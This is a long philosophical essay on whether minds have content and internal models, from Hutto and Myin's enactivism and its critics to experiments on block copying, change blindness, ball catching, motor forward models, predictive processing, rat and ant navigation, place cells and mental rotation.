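In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin argue that basic minds have no content, and that only creatures who have grown up with a shared culture and language have it. A state has content, in their sense, if it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. They call the task of explaining content in natural-scientific terms the hard problem of content, and they think nobody has solved it.

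They begin with information. Smoke varies with fire, but it isn't true or false of the fire. However reliably two things vary together, that doesn't make either one true of the other. Dretske had added functions to information because information alone leaves no room for error.

Hutto and Myin's case therefore depends on what they say about functions. They accept that evolution has made frogs respond to flies, and that the response is aimed at flies. They deny that the frog thereby takes a fly to be something, as a person may take a cow to be a horse. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal to reproduce, and where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were mostly food, so snapping at them helped. A state that meant "food" would have produced the same snaps as a state that meant "small dark moving thing", so selection would not have favoured either over the other. Millikan and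 Neander think a better theory would settle which of the two the state means. For Hutto and Myin, the question has no answer because the frog's state has no content that could be true or false.

Hutto and Myin therefore keep much of Millikan's theory but use it to explain only how an organism's states are directed at things. They call the result teleosemiotics, a theory of signs without content. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, the critical review discussed earlier, likens it to the philosopher Stephen Stich's proposal in the early 1980s that psychology should explain behaviour by the form of inner states and ignore their meaning. The reviewer thinks Stich had more excuse, because theories that ground content in function were not yet available.

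### Is the standard too high?

Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, replied that philosophers had already solved the problem with theories that do not rest on covariation alone. He also accused Hutto and Myin of holding brains and language to different standards. Spoken words are physical events too, and their meanings arise from what people do with them. If natural facts about use and history are not enough to give a brain state content, it is hard to see how they could be enough for a sentence. Miłkowski thinks Hutto and Myin must either grant content to basic minds or deny it to language.

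They answer in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) that the problem is impossible to solve only for philosophers who restrict themselves to a narrow set of sciences. An explanation of how content arose can also use anthropology, developmental psychology and the study of other animals, and it need not reduce truth to causes and functions. They can point to a real difference between people and frogs, which is that people correct one another's mistakes, as when a child calls a cow a horse. But once they have relaxed the demand for a reduction, the hard problem is no longer a reason to reject Millikan's account, because she could also decline to reduce truth and seek only a natural history of it.

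Part of the disagreement is about what content requires. *Radicalizing Enactivism* requires truth, reference, accuracy and logical properties. A belief has all of these, including logical properties, since it can contradict another belief or follow from it. The state that guides a reach in the dark can be inaccurate without having logical properties. It can be wrong by two centimetres or by twenty, and the size of the error predicts how far the hand will miss. If content also required logical properties, then by definition only something like Fodor's inner sentences would have it.

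The more serious question is whether function can provide even this much. A heart that stops has failed, but it has not misrepresented anything. If failing to perform a function were the same as being wrong, every diseased organ would misrepresent something. Millikan's bee dances can fail in a more specific way. If the nectar is 300 metres north of the hive and a faulty dance sends bees 300 metres east, the particular error in the dance explains where they went. That explanation depends on a rule that pairs each possible dance with a place, and on the fact that bees have such dances because following the rule led them to food.

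This suggests a way to limit the force of the frog example. Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's state represents, but they agree about where the state represents it as being. The same holds for the cup in the dark. Even if nothing settles whether the state represents a cup, a graspable thing or a source of coffee, it represents the same location in each case, and it misrepresents that location if someone has moved the cup. So the argument from indeterminacy shows only that some of the content theorists ascribe to animals is too specific, not that animals have no content at all.

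Hutto and Myin can reply that the word "wrong" is unnecessary. The cup caused a state, the state moved the arm, and the cup was no longer there. This causal account of the miss is complete, but it omits why such states exist, which is that matching the positions of things has usually got hands to them. Adding this fact means describing a state that is supposed to match something and does not. Whether to call that mismatch falsehood is partly a choice of words, and for a thermostat or a fly the choice makes little difference.

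*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter test that does not mention language. A representation must be about something, the system's use of it must be sensitive to what it is about, and when it is wrong, the error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not just for an observer. A frog that goes on snapping at pellets would seem to fail the last part of this test. The person whose hand closes on nothing would pass, because they notice the miss and change where they reach. A rat that learns from its errors might pass too. If so, there would be a good deal of content in animals between the fly, which seems to have none by this test, and people who can talk.

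Wu's requirement that use be sensitive to content is harder to accept. Under Fodor's formality condition, a process responds only to a symbol's form, not its meaning, so no state in a mind that works as Fodor describes would meet this requirement. Yet Wu counts Fodor's theory among those that try to explain representations of this kind.

### From minds without content to minds with it

Wu's main claim is that theories on all sides begin too late. Fodor's theory starts with a mind that already has symbols. Theories of function start with states that some mechanism already uses as guides. Hutto and Myin start with creatures that have no content and must then explain how some of them came to have it. Wu wrote the paper because it is unclear whether large language models have made the transition to having content, but the same puzzle arises for animals.

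The charge against the theories of function seems too strong. Suppose a mutation gives a rabbit neurons that happen to fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. At first the neurons only link a cause to an effect. If the link saves rabbits, it spreads, and after enough generations the neurons have the function of responding to dogs. Selection can start before anything has content. If having such a function is enough for content, this is an account of how content arises gradually, without a first moment. If it is not enough, the theories are wrong about what content is. That is Hutto and Myin's objection, and it does not depend on where the theories begin.

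For enactivists the gap is much wider, since it lies between animals and people who talk. Many philosophers have thought that content comes from social practices, in which people treat some uses of a sign as correct and others as mistakes. *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking* sets out the difficulty with this view. Thinking with content develops through taking part in social practices, which requires intelligence. Intelligence requires states that are directed at things, and being directed at something requires content, so people would already need content in order to acquire it.

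Hutto and Satne, in *The Natural Origins of Content*, escape the circle by dropping the last step. A creature can be directed at food, danger or another creature without representing them truly or falsely, which is enough for it to join in simple shared activities. Over time, these activities become practices with standards, and content appears along with them. This removes the contradiction, but it does not explain how a group of creatures without content comes to have standards. The members would have to act alike, notice when someone departs from the pattern, and correct them. It would help to know what makes them tend to conform and how this differs from merely copying one another.

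The philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny agrees that an account of this sort is worth having but puts its stages in a different order. In *Content, Control and Display*, he suggests that our practice of interpreting one another grew out of much more complex control of behaviour that already relied on representations. On this view, people had thoughts that could be right or wrong before they began to discuss them. This order makes the first conversations easier to understand, because a person who corrects someone's use of a word has to remember how others used it, often when the thing it names is out of sight. Hutto and Myin think even this kind of remembering and imagining can begin without content.

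## Evidence: do seeing and catching use an internal model?

Experimenters can measure how much of a scene people store and how much they use it, even if philosophers disagree about whether remembering has content. These measurements bear on claim (a), that perception and action depend on a rich internal model of the surroundings. Marr and Fodor's side has usually accepted this claim, while Gibson, Brooks and the enactivists reject it.

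### Copying blocks

In 1995 Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and Jeff Pelz published an experiment in which people copied a random pattern of eight coloured blocks on a computer screen as fast as they could. They used a mouse to drag blocks from a store to a work area while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition* (Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues, 1997) reports that people sometimes looked at the pattern as many as 18 times, although memorising it two blocks at a time would take only four looks.

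The most common routine was to look at the pattern, pick up a block, look at the pattern again and put the block down. This took about 3 seconds a block. Looking only once, before picking up the block, took about 2 seconds, and not looking at all took 1.5. People in a hurry mostly chose the slowest of the usual routines, apparently because it let them remember only one thing at a time, first the block's colour and then its position.

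Two variations of the experiment count against explaining the extra looks as idle checking, possible because the eyes move faster than the hand, or as a precaution against a poor memory. Looks at the pattern fell from 1.3 per block to 0.7 when all the blocks were the same colour, so that people could remember them in groups, and to 1.0 when the experimenters moved the pattern 70 degrees away from the copy. People with an unreliable memory should have checked more often after the longer movement between pattern and copy.

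In another variation, with only three participants, the computer changed the colour of a block in the pattern while the person's eyes were moving toward it. If they had not yet picked up a block, they looked at the pattern only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual, although they had already looked at it several times. If they had picked up a block of the old colour, they looked about 129 milliseconds longer. Most of the time they did not notice the change and found another place in the pattern for the block they were holding. They seemed to keep a colour in mind only while they needed it.

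Pelz, in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, repeated the basic task with real blocks and found that people looked at the pattern an average of 1.51 times per block. They could have looked less often, since in an earlier test people had copied patterns of up to four blocks from memory with few errors. In Pelz's task, the average fell from two looks for the first block to 1.2 for the last, so people must have been learning something about the pattern as they went.

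More recent work suggests that people weigh the effort of looking against the effort of remembering. Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021), in *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, had 24 people copy arrangements of eight realistic objects in virtual reality. When the arrangement was straight ahead, people relied on a single remembered feature, either what an object was or where it went, in 60% of cases. When they had to turn 135 degrees to see it, they relied on about two features on average. They would have finished sooner if they had remembered more, although the gain levelled off after two or three features. Luo and Franchak (2022) list other factors that affect this choice, including time pressure and the consequences of mistakes.

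These results support Brooks's idea that the world is its own best model, at least for people who can look at it with little effort. But they concern what people choose to store, and people who can remember four blocks have the means to build a model.

### Changes that people miss

Change blindness seemed to show a more basic limit. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated a photograph with an altered version, such as one with a railing moved. Each image appeared for 240 milliseconds, with a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds in between. Viewers knew that something would change and searched for it. On average, they needed 17.1 alternations, or 10.9 seconds, to find a change in a part of the scene that nobody in a separate group had mentioned when describing it, and 7.3 alternations for parts that people did mention. Without the blank screens they needed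 only 1.4, because a sudden change in one place normally catches the eye. A blank screen prevents this by making the whole picture change at once.

The changes were easy to see once viewers knew where to look, and viewers found them much faster when given a word naming the part of the scene that changed. Rensink and his colleagues concluded that people perceive a change only in something they are attending to, and that they never form a complete, detailed representation of the scene.

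Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin tested the question outside the laboratory in 1998. An experimenter stopped people on the Cornell campus and asked for directions. After ten or fifteen seconds, two men carried a door between them, and behind it the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers, who differed in height and clothing. Only 7 of 15 people noticed, and all 7 were students of about the same age as the experimenters. When the same experimenters dressed as construction workers, only 4 of 12 students noticed. One student who missed the change explained that she had simply seen a construction worker.

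O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë built a theory on results like these. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they describe the world as an "outside memory" that people consult by moving their eyes. On this account, seeing is exploring the world with a practical grasp of the regular ways sensory input changes as one moves, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. When someone walks forward, the pattern of light on the retina expands, and when they blink, it goes blank. Blinking does nothing to sounds, but turning the head changes how much sooner a sound reaches one ear than the other. O'Regan and Noë argue that differences of this kind distinguish seeing from hearing.

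One of their examples is a device that Charles Lenay gave to blind and blindfolded people. It has a single light sensor on the forefinger and vibrates or beeps whenever the finger points at a light. People who moved their arms soon stopped noticing the vibrations and began to sense objects in front of them. The vibration's position on the body made no difference. This is good evidence that the pattern of change under movement matters more than which nerve carries it.

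It is less clear whether the theory does without an internal model. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the brain abstracts laws from all the ways a shape's appearance changes with movement, and that these laws code the shape. A brain that has learned such laws could use them to predict what the eye would receive if the body moved. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes a fielder whose body somehow "knows" to step left when a ball drifts left, and calls this fit "attunement". A classical theorist could say that attunement means having a small model. The theory therefore opposes stored pictures more clearly than it opposes stored knowledge, and many defenders of representation would also give up stored pictures.

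### What people store without using

Viewers may miss a change in a scene because they never looked at the part that changed, or because they stored it but didn't compare it with the new version, so missing a change doesn't show that they stored nothing. Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson separated these possibilities in 2002. Twelve students looked at 36 computer-generated scenes, such as a desk with a notepad on it, for 20 seconds each. An eye tracker detected when a student had looked at the notepad and moved on. While the student's eyes were jumping to something on the other side of the scene, the computer replaced the notepad with a different notepad or another kind of object.

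The students reported 51% of the changes to another kind of object and 28% of the changes to another object of the same kind. They also reported a change in 9% of scenes where there was none, and they did no better than that when an object changed before they had looked at it. On average they had looked at nearly five other places before the change, and they did no worse as this number grew. They usually noticed the change only when they looked at the object again, several seconds later.

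Afterwards the students saw pairs of scenes that differed in one object and had to choose the one they had seen before. They were right 93% of the time when the two objects were of different kinds and 81% when they were of the same kind. Guessing would give 50%. Some of these memories were half an hour old. The result is hard to reconcile with Rensink's proposal that new input overwrites whatever people are not attending to. In a much older experiment, people who had looked at 2,560 pictures correctly picked out about 90% of those they were tested on.

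Yet people may remember details for a long time without using them. Võ and Wolfe (2012) note that objects people have looked at can stay in memory for hours or days. In their experiments, people who had spent thirty seconds memorising a scene did not find objects in it any faster afterwards. They were much faster only at finding objects they had already searched for. Searching again was apparently quicker than recalling where everything was.

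Memory does help guide where people look. Hayhoe, Karn and colleagues (2001) showed with another block-copying task that people use precise spatial memory to aim their eye movements. Hayhoe, Shrivastava and colleagues (2003), in *Visual memory and motor planning in a natural task*, recorded people making a sandwich. The sandwich makers mostly looked at things just before they needed information about them, but some of their behaviour required them to remember the table's layout.

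People therefore have a fairly good record of what they have looked at, but for many tasks they rely on a small part of it. This counts against the view that a person copying blocks consults a full inner copy of the scene. It is less of a problem for Marr, whose description of surfaces mainly concerns what the visual system works out from the light currently reaching the eye. Someone who looks at a block for a third of a second still has to separate it from the table, and none of these experiments shows how they do it.

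### Running to a ball

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed that a fielder can catch a fly ball without predicting anything, even though the fielder has to start running long before the ball comes down.

Suppose a ball comes straight toward a fielder who is already standing where it will land. Let *u* be its horizontal speed, *T* the time it spends in the air and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and ignore air resistance and the height of the fielder's eyes. After *t* seconds the ball's height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), which is zero at the start and at the end. Its horizontal distance from the fielder is *u*(*T* − *t*). If α is the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, then

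tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *u*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/2*u*.

The time remaining cancels out, so tan α grows at the constant rate *g*/(2*u*). For a ball that travels horizontally at 15 metres a second and lands 45 metres away after 3 seconds, tan α is 0.33 after one second and 0.65 after two.

For a fielder standing 5 metres too close, tan α is 0.39 after one second and 0.98 after two. Its growth is speeding up, so the fielder should run backward. For a fielder 5 metres too far away, tan α goes from 0.28 to 0.49 over the same second. Its growth is slowing down, so the fielder should run forward. A fielder who runs so that tan α keeps growing at a steady rate will reach the ball.

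The rule works because keeping tan α equal to *ct*, for some constant *c*, means that the ball's height above eye level is always *ct* times its horizontal distance from the fielder. When the ball has come down to eye level that height is zero, and since *ct* is not zero, the distance must be. This is true whatever the shape of the ball's path, so, as Dienes and McLeod (1993) pointed out in *How to Catch a Cricket Ball*, the rule generally works however much the air slows the ball, whereas someone who predicted the landing point would have to allow for air resistance.

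McLeod and Dienes (1996) tested the rule in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* by filming skilled fielders as they ran forward or backward to catch balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of tan α at zero. Someone who knew where the ball would land could run there and wait, but the rule brings the fielder to the spot just as the ball arrives. Peter McLeod, Nick Reed and Zoltan Dienes later extended the rule to balls that go to one side by also controlling how fast the fielder turns to keep the ball in view. A simulated fielder using the extended rule took paths indistinguishable from those of real fielders.

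Filming fielders cannot fully separate the two explanations, because real balls obey the laws of physics and both methods end in a catch. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren used virtual reality to change the vertical motion of a ball during its flight. Suppose a ball stops accelerating at its highest point and comes down in a straight line to where it would have landed anyway. For a fielder waiting there, tan α stops growing. A fielder who had predicted the landing point would stay still, but one following the rule would start to run forward. The fielders in the experiment ran as the rule predicts, not as they would have if they had predicted the ball's path.

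### The reply from optimal control

Boris Belousov, Gerhard Neumann, Constantin Rothkopf and Jan Peters gave the classical side a strong answer in 2016. They gave a simulated catcher a model of the ball's flight, uncertain vision and delayed reactions, and calculated the best way for it to run. When the catcher had enough time and could watch the ball throughout, the best way to run resembled Chapman's rule and the other proposed simple rules. When its reactions were slow relative to the ball's flight time, or its vision was poor, it did best to predict where the ball would land and run there.

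So the fact that a fielder's run fits the rule does not show whether the fielder has a model. Belousov and his colleagues used a model to work out the best policy, but a fielder could learn the same policy through years of practice and then follow it without a model. In Marr's terms, they gave a computational theory of catching, which leaves open which algorithm the brain uses.

Their prediction about time pressure does fit what batsmen do. In cricket the ball bounces and reaches the batsman in little more than half a second. Michael Land and McLeod, the co-discoverer of the fielders' habits, recorded batsmen's eye movements in 2000. The batsmen watched the ball leave the bowling machine, then moved their eyes to where it would bounce and waited for it there. Better batsmen did this sooner. The eyes cannot get ahead of a ball by following it, so the batsmen were predicting in some way, though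 the prediction may come from a learned link between the start of the ball's flight and a place to look.

An experiment in space seemed to show that the prediction takes gravity into account. Joseph McIntyre, Myrka Zago, Alain Berthoz and Francesco Lacquaniti reported in 2001 that astronauts in orbit started to catch a ball earlier, relative to its arrival, than they did on Earth. McIntyre's team concluded that the brain contains a model of gravity and had expected the ball to speed up. Robin Baurès and colleagues argued in 2007 that a simpler account could explain the result. If people start to move when tau, Lee's measure of the time to contact, falls to a fixed value, they will start earlier in orbit even if they ignore gravity. Tau is accurate in orbit, where the ball keeps a steady speed, but on Earth a falling ball speeds up and arrives sooner than tau indicates, so people start later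 relative to its arrival. The case for a model therefore depends on finer details of the timing.

### Predicting one's own movements

The strongest evidence for internal models comes from how people control their own arms. Signals from the eyes or muscles take roughly a tenth of a second to correct a movement. A hand moving at one metre a second travels 10 centimetres in that time, so a brain that only reacted to signals would always be correcting a position that the hand had left. A forward model solves this problem by using the arm's current state and the command the brain is sending to predict where the arm will be. An inverse model works in the other direction, from the movement a person wants to make to the command that will produce it.

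Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi published the classic experiment on learning such models in 1994. People held the handle of a robot arm and moved it to nearby targets while the robot's motors pushed the hand with a force that depended on its velocity. For example, a robot might push to the right with 10 newtons for every metre per second of forward speed, so a hand moving forward at 0.3 metres per second would feel a push of 3 newtons. At first the pushes bent people's movements, but with practice the movements became nearly straight again.

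When Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi switched the pushes off without warning, people's hands curved in the opposite direction, because they were pushing against a force that was no longer there. This would not have happened if they had simply stiffened their arms. The effect also appeared in parts of the workspace where they had not practised, in a pattern that fitted the angles of the joints better than positions in the room. A list of memorised movements would not have carried over in this way.

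These people had learned an inverse model, or something that does the same job. In 1995 Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan looked for a forward model. People saw their hand briefly, then moved it left or right in the dark, while a motor sometimes helped or hindered the movement. When they heard a tone, they stopped and used the other hand to show where they thought the first one was. They tended to overestimate how far it had moved. This error grew during the first second of movement, then gradually shrank.

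Wolpert and his colleagues explained the pattern by combining a prediction with signals from the arm:

estimate = prediction + *K* × (signal − prediction).

*K* is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the signal is more reliable than the prediction. If the prediction is 20 centimetres with a variance of 1, and the signal is 23 centimetres with a variance of 2, the best value for *K* is 1/(1 + 2) = ⅓, and the estimate is 21 centimetres. Early in the movement, people rely mainly on the prediction, which is slightly too large, and the error accumulates. Later, signals from the arm correct the error, which would keep growing if people relied on prediction alone.

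More recent work suggests a more limited role for forward models. Alkis Hadjiosif, John Krakauer and Adrian Haith (2021) had 47 people, across three experiments, reach for targets while a screen showed their movements mirror-reversed. Normally, if the cursor ends up to the left of the target, a person can correct the error by moving the hand further to the right next time, but on a reversed screen this makes the error worse. A person who updated a forward model and used it to plan the next reach would learn to correct in the opposite direction. But people's unconscious adjustments kept increasing the error, as if the error changed the motor command directly. The researchers accepted that people use forward models to keep track of where the body is, but doubted that they use them to plan reaches.

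So claim (a) is partly right for movement. People learn models of their own arms, and errors in those models can explain what they do next. But the models are small, and predicting where your hand will be over the next tenth of a second does not require the kind of central description of the room that Brooks denied robots need.

### Predictive processing

Some theorists think that the whole brain works by the kind of correction in Wolpert's equation. On this view, called predictive processing, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, which sends back up only the error, the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The brain reduces the error by revising its predictions or by acting, for instance by moving the eyes to get the input it expected.

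Ballard also helped pioneer this approach. In 1999 he and Rajesh Rao trained a small network of this type on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its error units responded to a short line but much less to a longer one, as many cells in the visual cortex do. In natural scenes short edges are usually parts of longer ones, so the higher level could predict a long line, which left little error. When Rao and Ballard removed the predictions from the higher level, the effect disappeared. The model offered an explanation for the signals from later to earlier visual areas, which Marr's strict sequence had left out.

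Direct evidence for error signals in the brain is harder to interpret. In 2012 Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener let mice run through a virtual tunnel that moved as they ran. When the scene suddenly stopped while the mouse was still running, some cells in the primary visual cortex fired strongly, as they should if they signal a failed prediction. In 2021, however, Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem showed mice stripes that moved at speeds unrelated to the animals' running. Many cells also responded strongly when the stripes stopped, especially if the mouse was running. Cells that respond best to slow movement and are more active during running would behave like this without predicting anything.

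Defenders of representation say the theory supports their view, because the brain needs a model of what causes its input in order to predict that input. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy holds that the brain has access only to its own sensory states and must infer what causes them. This is close to the view that Fodor and Pylyshyn defended against Gibson.

Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld use the same mathematics to argue against internal models. Their example is two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam, which gradually fall into step because each moves the beam slightly. One can describe either clock as reducing its error about the other, but neither has a model. Bruineberg and his co-authors think an animal reduces error in a similar sense, by keeping itself in a workable relation with its surroundings. Anyone convinced by van Gelder's account of the governor should find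 this example convincing too, but Bechtel's objections apply to both.

Andy Clark takes a middle position, on which a predictive brain may learn models that need little computation and suit a particular action. Chapman's rule would then be a prediction that tan α will keep growing steadily, which the fielder makes true by running. This description fits equally well whether or not the fielder has a model of the ball's flight. Predictive processing is compatible with claim (a) being true or false, so its success would not settle the claim.

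### What result would settle it

For seeing, it is still unclear how much of what people store they use when they are free to look, and experiments like Ballard's and Draschkow's can answer this one task at a time. A sharper test is possible for catching, but hiding the ball halfway through its flight would not be enough, because a fielder without a model could still reach the right place. Without air resistance, a fielder who follows Chapman's rule from the start runs at a constant speed, and could keep running at that speed after the ball vanished. The one who began 5 metres too far away runs forward at about 1.7 metres a second for the whole 3 seconds.

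The hidden part of the flight must therefore differ from the part the fielder has seen. In virtual reality, red and blue balls could follow the same path up to the highest point, after which the red ones would fall more steeply. Fielders would practise with both in full view. The experimenter would then hide each ball from its highest point onward and have the fielders start from new places, so that they could not rely on a memorised run. If they went to the right place for each colour, they would have to be using some model of how each kind of ball falls. If they ran the same way for both, even after long practice, they would have been catching without one.

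## Evidence: planning and thinking about absent things

A fielder may lose sight of a ball for a second or so, but someone planning next year's holiday has to think about a beach they have never seen and may never visit. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing*, argued that opponents of representation had not yet explained thinking of this kind. They granted that Brooks's robots and Watt's governor work without internal representations. But the things these systems respond to are always there to act on them. A wall reflects a robot's sonar, and a flywheel turns the governor's spindle.

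Clark and Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if solving it depends on something absent, merely possible or non-existent. They also included problems that depend on something present whose physical signs have little in common. For example, the Pope's ring, robes and staff all belong to him, but nothing in the light they reflect shows this. Clark and Toribio thought a system could treat such things alike only by first grouping them under a single inner state, which would then stand for the property they share.

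One example comes from macaques. A monkey that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights. Other monkeys that have seen the grooming avoid fighting the groomer, even long after the grooming has ended.

Clark and Toribio accepted that an explanation without representations was conceivable, but thought nobody had produced one for problems like these. Facchin therefore reads their argument as an empirical challenge. This reading is useful because decades of experiments have examined how animals and people deal with absent things.

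### Rats and short cuts

In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues trained rats to cross a round table and follow an alley with several turns to a box of food. They then blocked the alley and opened eighteen straight paths leading out from the table in different directions. According to the radio station WVAS (2013), rats that had learned only which movements led to food should have taken path 9 or 10, the most similar to the old one, while rats with something like a map should have taken path 6, which pointed toward the food. About 36% of the rats took path 6, more than took any other, and in a 1948 paper Tolman cited the result as evidence that rats form "cognitive maps". Psychologists usually take this paper as the point when Tolman gave up behaviourism, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading badly distorts the text.

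Tolman's famous result has held up badly. A lamp near the food shone along the last stretch of the maze, so the rats may simply have headed for the light. In March 2026 a researcher who posts as elduvelle (2026) announced a meta-analysis of eighty years of work on the maze. The most solid attempts to repeat the experiment gave completely different results, and those with results like Tolman's were too small or poorly designed.

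People do no better. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, found no sign that travelling the route had given people an integrated map of it, though they could use a light over the goal as a beacon. In all three experiments in *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices*, people in a virtual copy of Tolman's maze either followed the old route or headed for the light.

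In *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, Dudchenko and Grieves (2013) gave eight rats 110 training trials through four square enclosures joined by alleys. When the usual route was closed, the rats did not prefer a short cut over the other alleys. In a later experiment with eleven new rats, the only ones that took a short cut had already explored it without finding food there.

Those rats must have kept a record of a path that had never brought them a reward, which a theory based on rewards alone does not predict. But the record need only link places to one another, without the distances and directions a rat would need to work out a new route.

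Singer, Abroms and Zentall (2006), in *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats*, found evidence that rats can form a simple map of their surroundings. Their rats learned to find food in two of the three boxes of a three-armed maze, then had to choose between two new paths. They favoured the path to a box that had held food, although they had no landmarks to guide them. Claims like this are hard to establish. According to *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, Tolman counted new short cuts as a mark of a map, but an animal may also find one by recognising a familiar landmark from a new angle or by keeping track of its own movements. In 2020 Lee Harten, Yossi Yovel and colleagues reported that young fruit bats, which they had tracked since their first flights outdoors, flew directly between places by routes they had never used. However, a bat high above the ground can often see familiar landmarks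 from far away.

### The ant's way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* look for dead insects on salt pans in the Sahara, where there are few landmarks, and then walk back to the nest in a straight line. They can do this by keeping track of their own movements. Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. If it has kept a running total of its movements, the total gives the way home, which is 30 metres west and 40 metres south, or 50 metres in a straight line. The same method works for a winding path, with more steps to add.

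The biologist Rüdiger Wehner and his colleagues found that they could mislead desert ants by moving them. If someone picks up an ant at food 50 metres from its nest and puts it down 100 metres further east, it walks about 50 metres in the direction that would have taken it home, then searches around a spot 100 metres east of the nest. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf showed that the ants measure distance by their steps. They caught ants at food 10 metres from the nest, lengthened the legs of some with stilts made of pig bristles, and shortened the legs of others. The ants on stilts walked about 15 metres before they began to search, and the ants with shortened legs walked about 6.

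If someone catches an ant at the nest entrance after it has walked home and releases it on the same unfamiliar ground, it searches nearby instead of setting off for 50 metres. Both ants see the same sky and ground, so the difference must be inside them. Some state in the ant must preserve the equivalent of a distance and a direction. The ant does not need a map of how places on the salt pan relate to one another.

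This state is tiny, but it has the features that theorists usually require of a representation. It stands in for the position of a nest that the ant cannot sense, the ant uses it to return to the nest, and when an experimenter moves the ant, the state is wrong by exactly the distance moved.

Facchin thinks that animals and people rarely have to rely on such states, because their surroundings usually supply the missing information. In Facchin's example, Benedetta lands at an airport 60 kilometres from Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She has no inner map of the city because she has never been there. She follows signs, looks at her phone or asks people, counts three stops on the underground, and comes up in front of the cathedral. Facchin concludes that the cathedral's absence is no reason to think she represents its location, but does not claim that she has no representations at all.

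That seems right about people in cities, who have filled their surroundings with signs, but nobody has put up signs on the salt pan. Even Benedetta has to keep count of the stops she has passed, and these are as absent as the cathedral.

### Cells for places

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. In 2005 Torkel Hafting, May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues found cells in a neighbouring area that each fire at many places arranged in a triangular grid. Both kinds can keep firing in their usual places when the lights go out. In 2025 Shaked Palgi, Nachum Ulanovsky and colleagues reported recordings from fruit bats flying outdoors on an island. Some cells fired whenever a bat flew in a certain compass direction, anywhere on the island.

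A cell could fire whenever an animal is in one corner of a room without anything in the brain using that information, so the names "place cell" and "grid cell" don't establish that the brain contains a map. Dudchenko and Grieves noted that their rats failed to take a new short cut despite having dedicated cells for location and direction. In 2020, Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues provided better evidence that the brain uses the information in place cells. They trained mice to lick for a reward at a certain point in a virtual corridor. When the researchers artificially activated a few cells that normally fire at that point, the mice licked as though they had reached it.

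Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found in 2013 that place cells also fire for places where the rat is not. Their rats looked for chocolate in a 2-metre-square arena with 36 small wells. On every other trial the chocolate was in a "home" well, which changed from day to day, and on the trials in between it was in a random well. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 cells at once. When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence, as if it were running very fast along a path. Before the rat set off for the home well, these sequences tended to lead there, and they matched the path it was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This was true even when the rat had never run from that spot to that well before.

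The rats must therefore have inner states for places they are not in, and these states can follow one another in an order that fits the arena. Replaying past runs would not be enough to explain these sequences. In a study published in 2022, John Widloski and Foster moved barriers around in a similar arena, and the sequences went around the barriers' new positions.

However, the rats may not use the sequences to choose a route. In a different task, Anna Gillespie, Loren Frank and colleagues found in 2021 that the sequences tended to lead to places where the rats had found food earlier or had not been for a while, and were largely unrelated to where the rats went next. In that task, the sequences may have helped the rats store memories.

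In 2023 Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues showed that rats have some control over the activity of their place cells. A computer read these cells and moved an object in a virtual-reality display to whichever location they indicated. The rats learned to bring the object to a distant goal by activating the cells for that goal while staying where they were, so their own position could not have triggered those cells.

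### Turning an object in the mind

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed that something similar happens when people think about shapes. Eight people looked at 1,600 pairs of drawings of objects made of ten cubes, and reported whether the two drawings in each pair showed the same object. For pairs that did, the time people took rose in a straight line with the angle between the two views, from about 1 second for no difference to more than 4 seconds for 180 degrees, a rate of about 60 degrees a second. The result was the same whether the turn was in the plane of the page or in depth.

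Both drawings stayed in view, so only the positions in between were absent. In 1976 Lynn Cooper tested whether people mentally pass through those positions. She asked people to imagine a shape turning, then showed them the shape, or its mirror image, at some angle. They were quickest to tell which it was when it appeared at the angle their imagined shape should have reached by then, even if they had never seen it at that angle.

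Some inner state must therefore change gradually and keep track of the object's orientation, but it need not be a picture. Pylyshyn thought that people who set out to imagine a turning object simply make the turn last as long as they know a real one would. Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson reported in 2024 that people who cannot form visual images can do the mental rotation task, more slowly than others but more accurately.

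### Maps that do not add up

The distances and angles on an accurate map are consistent with one another, but people's knowledge of places is often inconsistent. In 1983 Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked people who lived in Cambridge to judge the angles between streets at three junctions that formed a triangle. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but the estimates added up to more, because people judged most of the angles to be closer to 90 degrees than they were. Reno is west of San Diego, but Americans in another study judged it to be east, presumably because Nevada is east of California.

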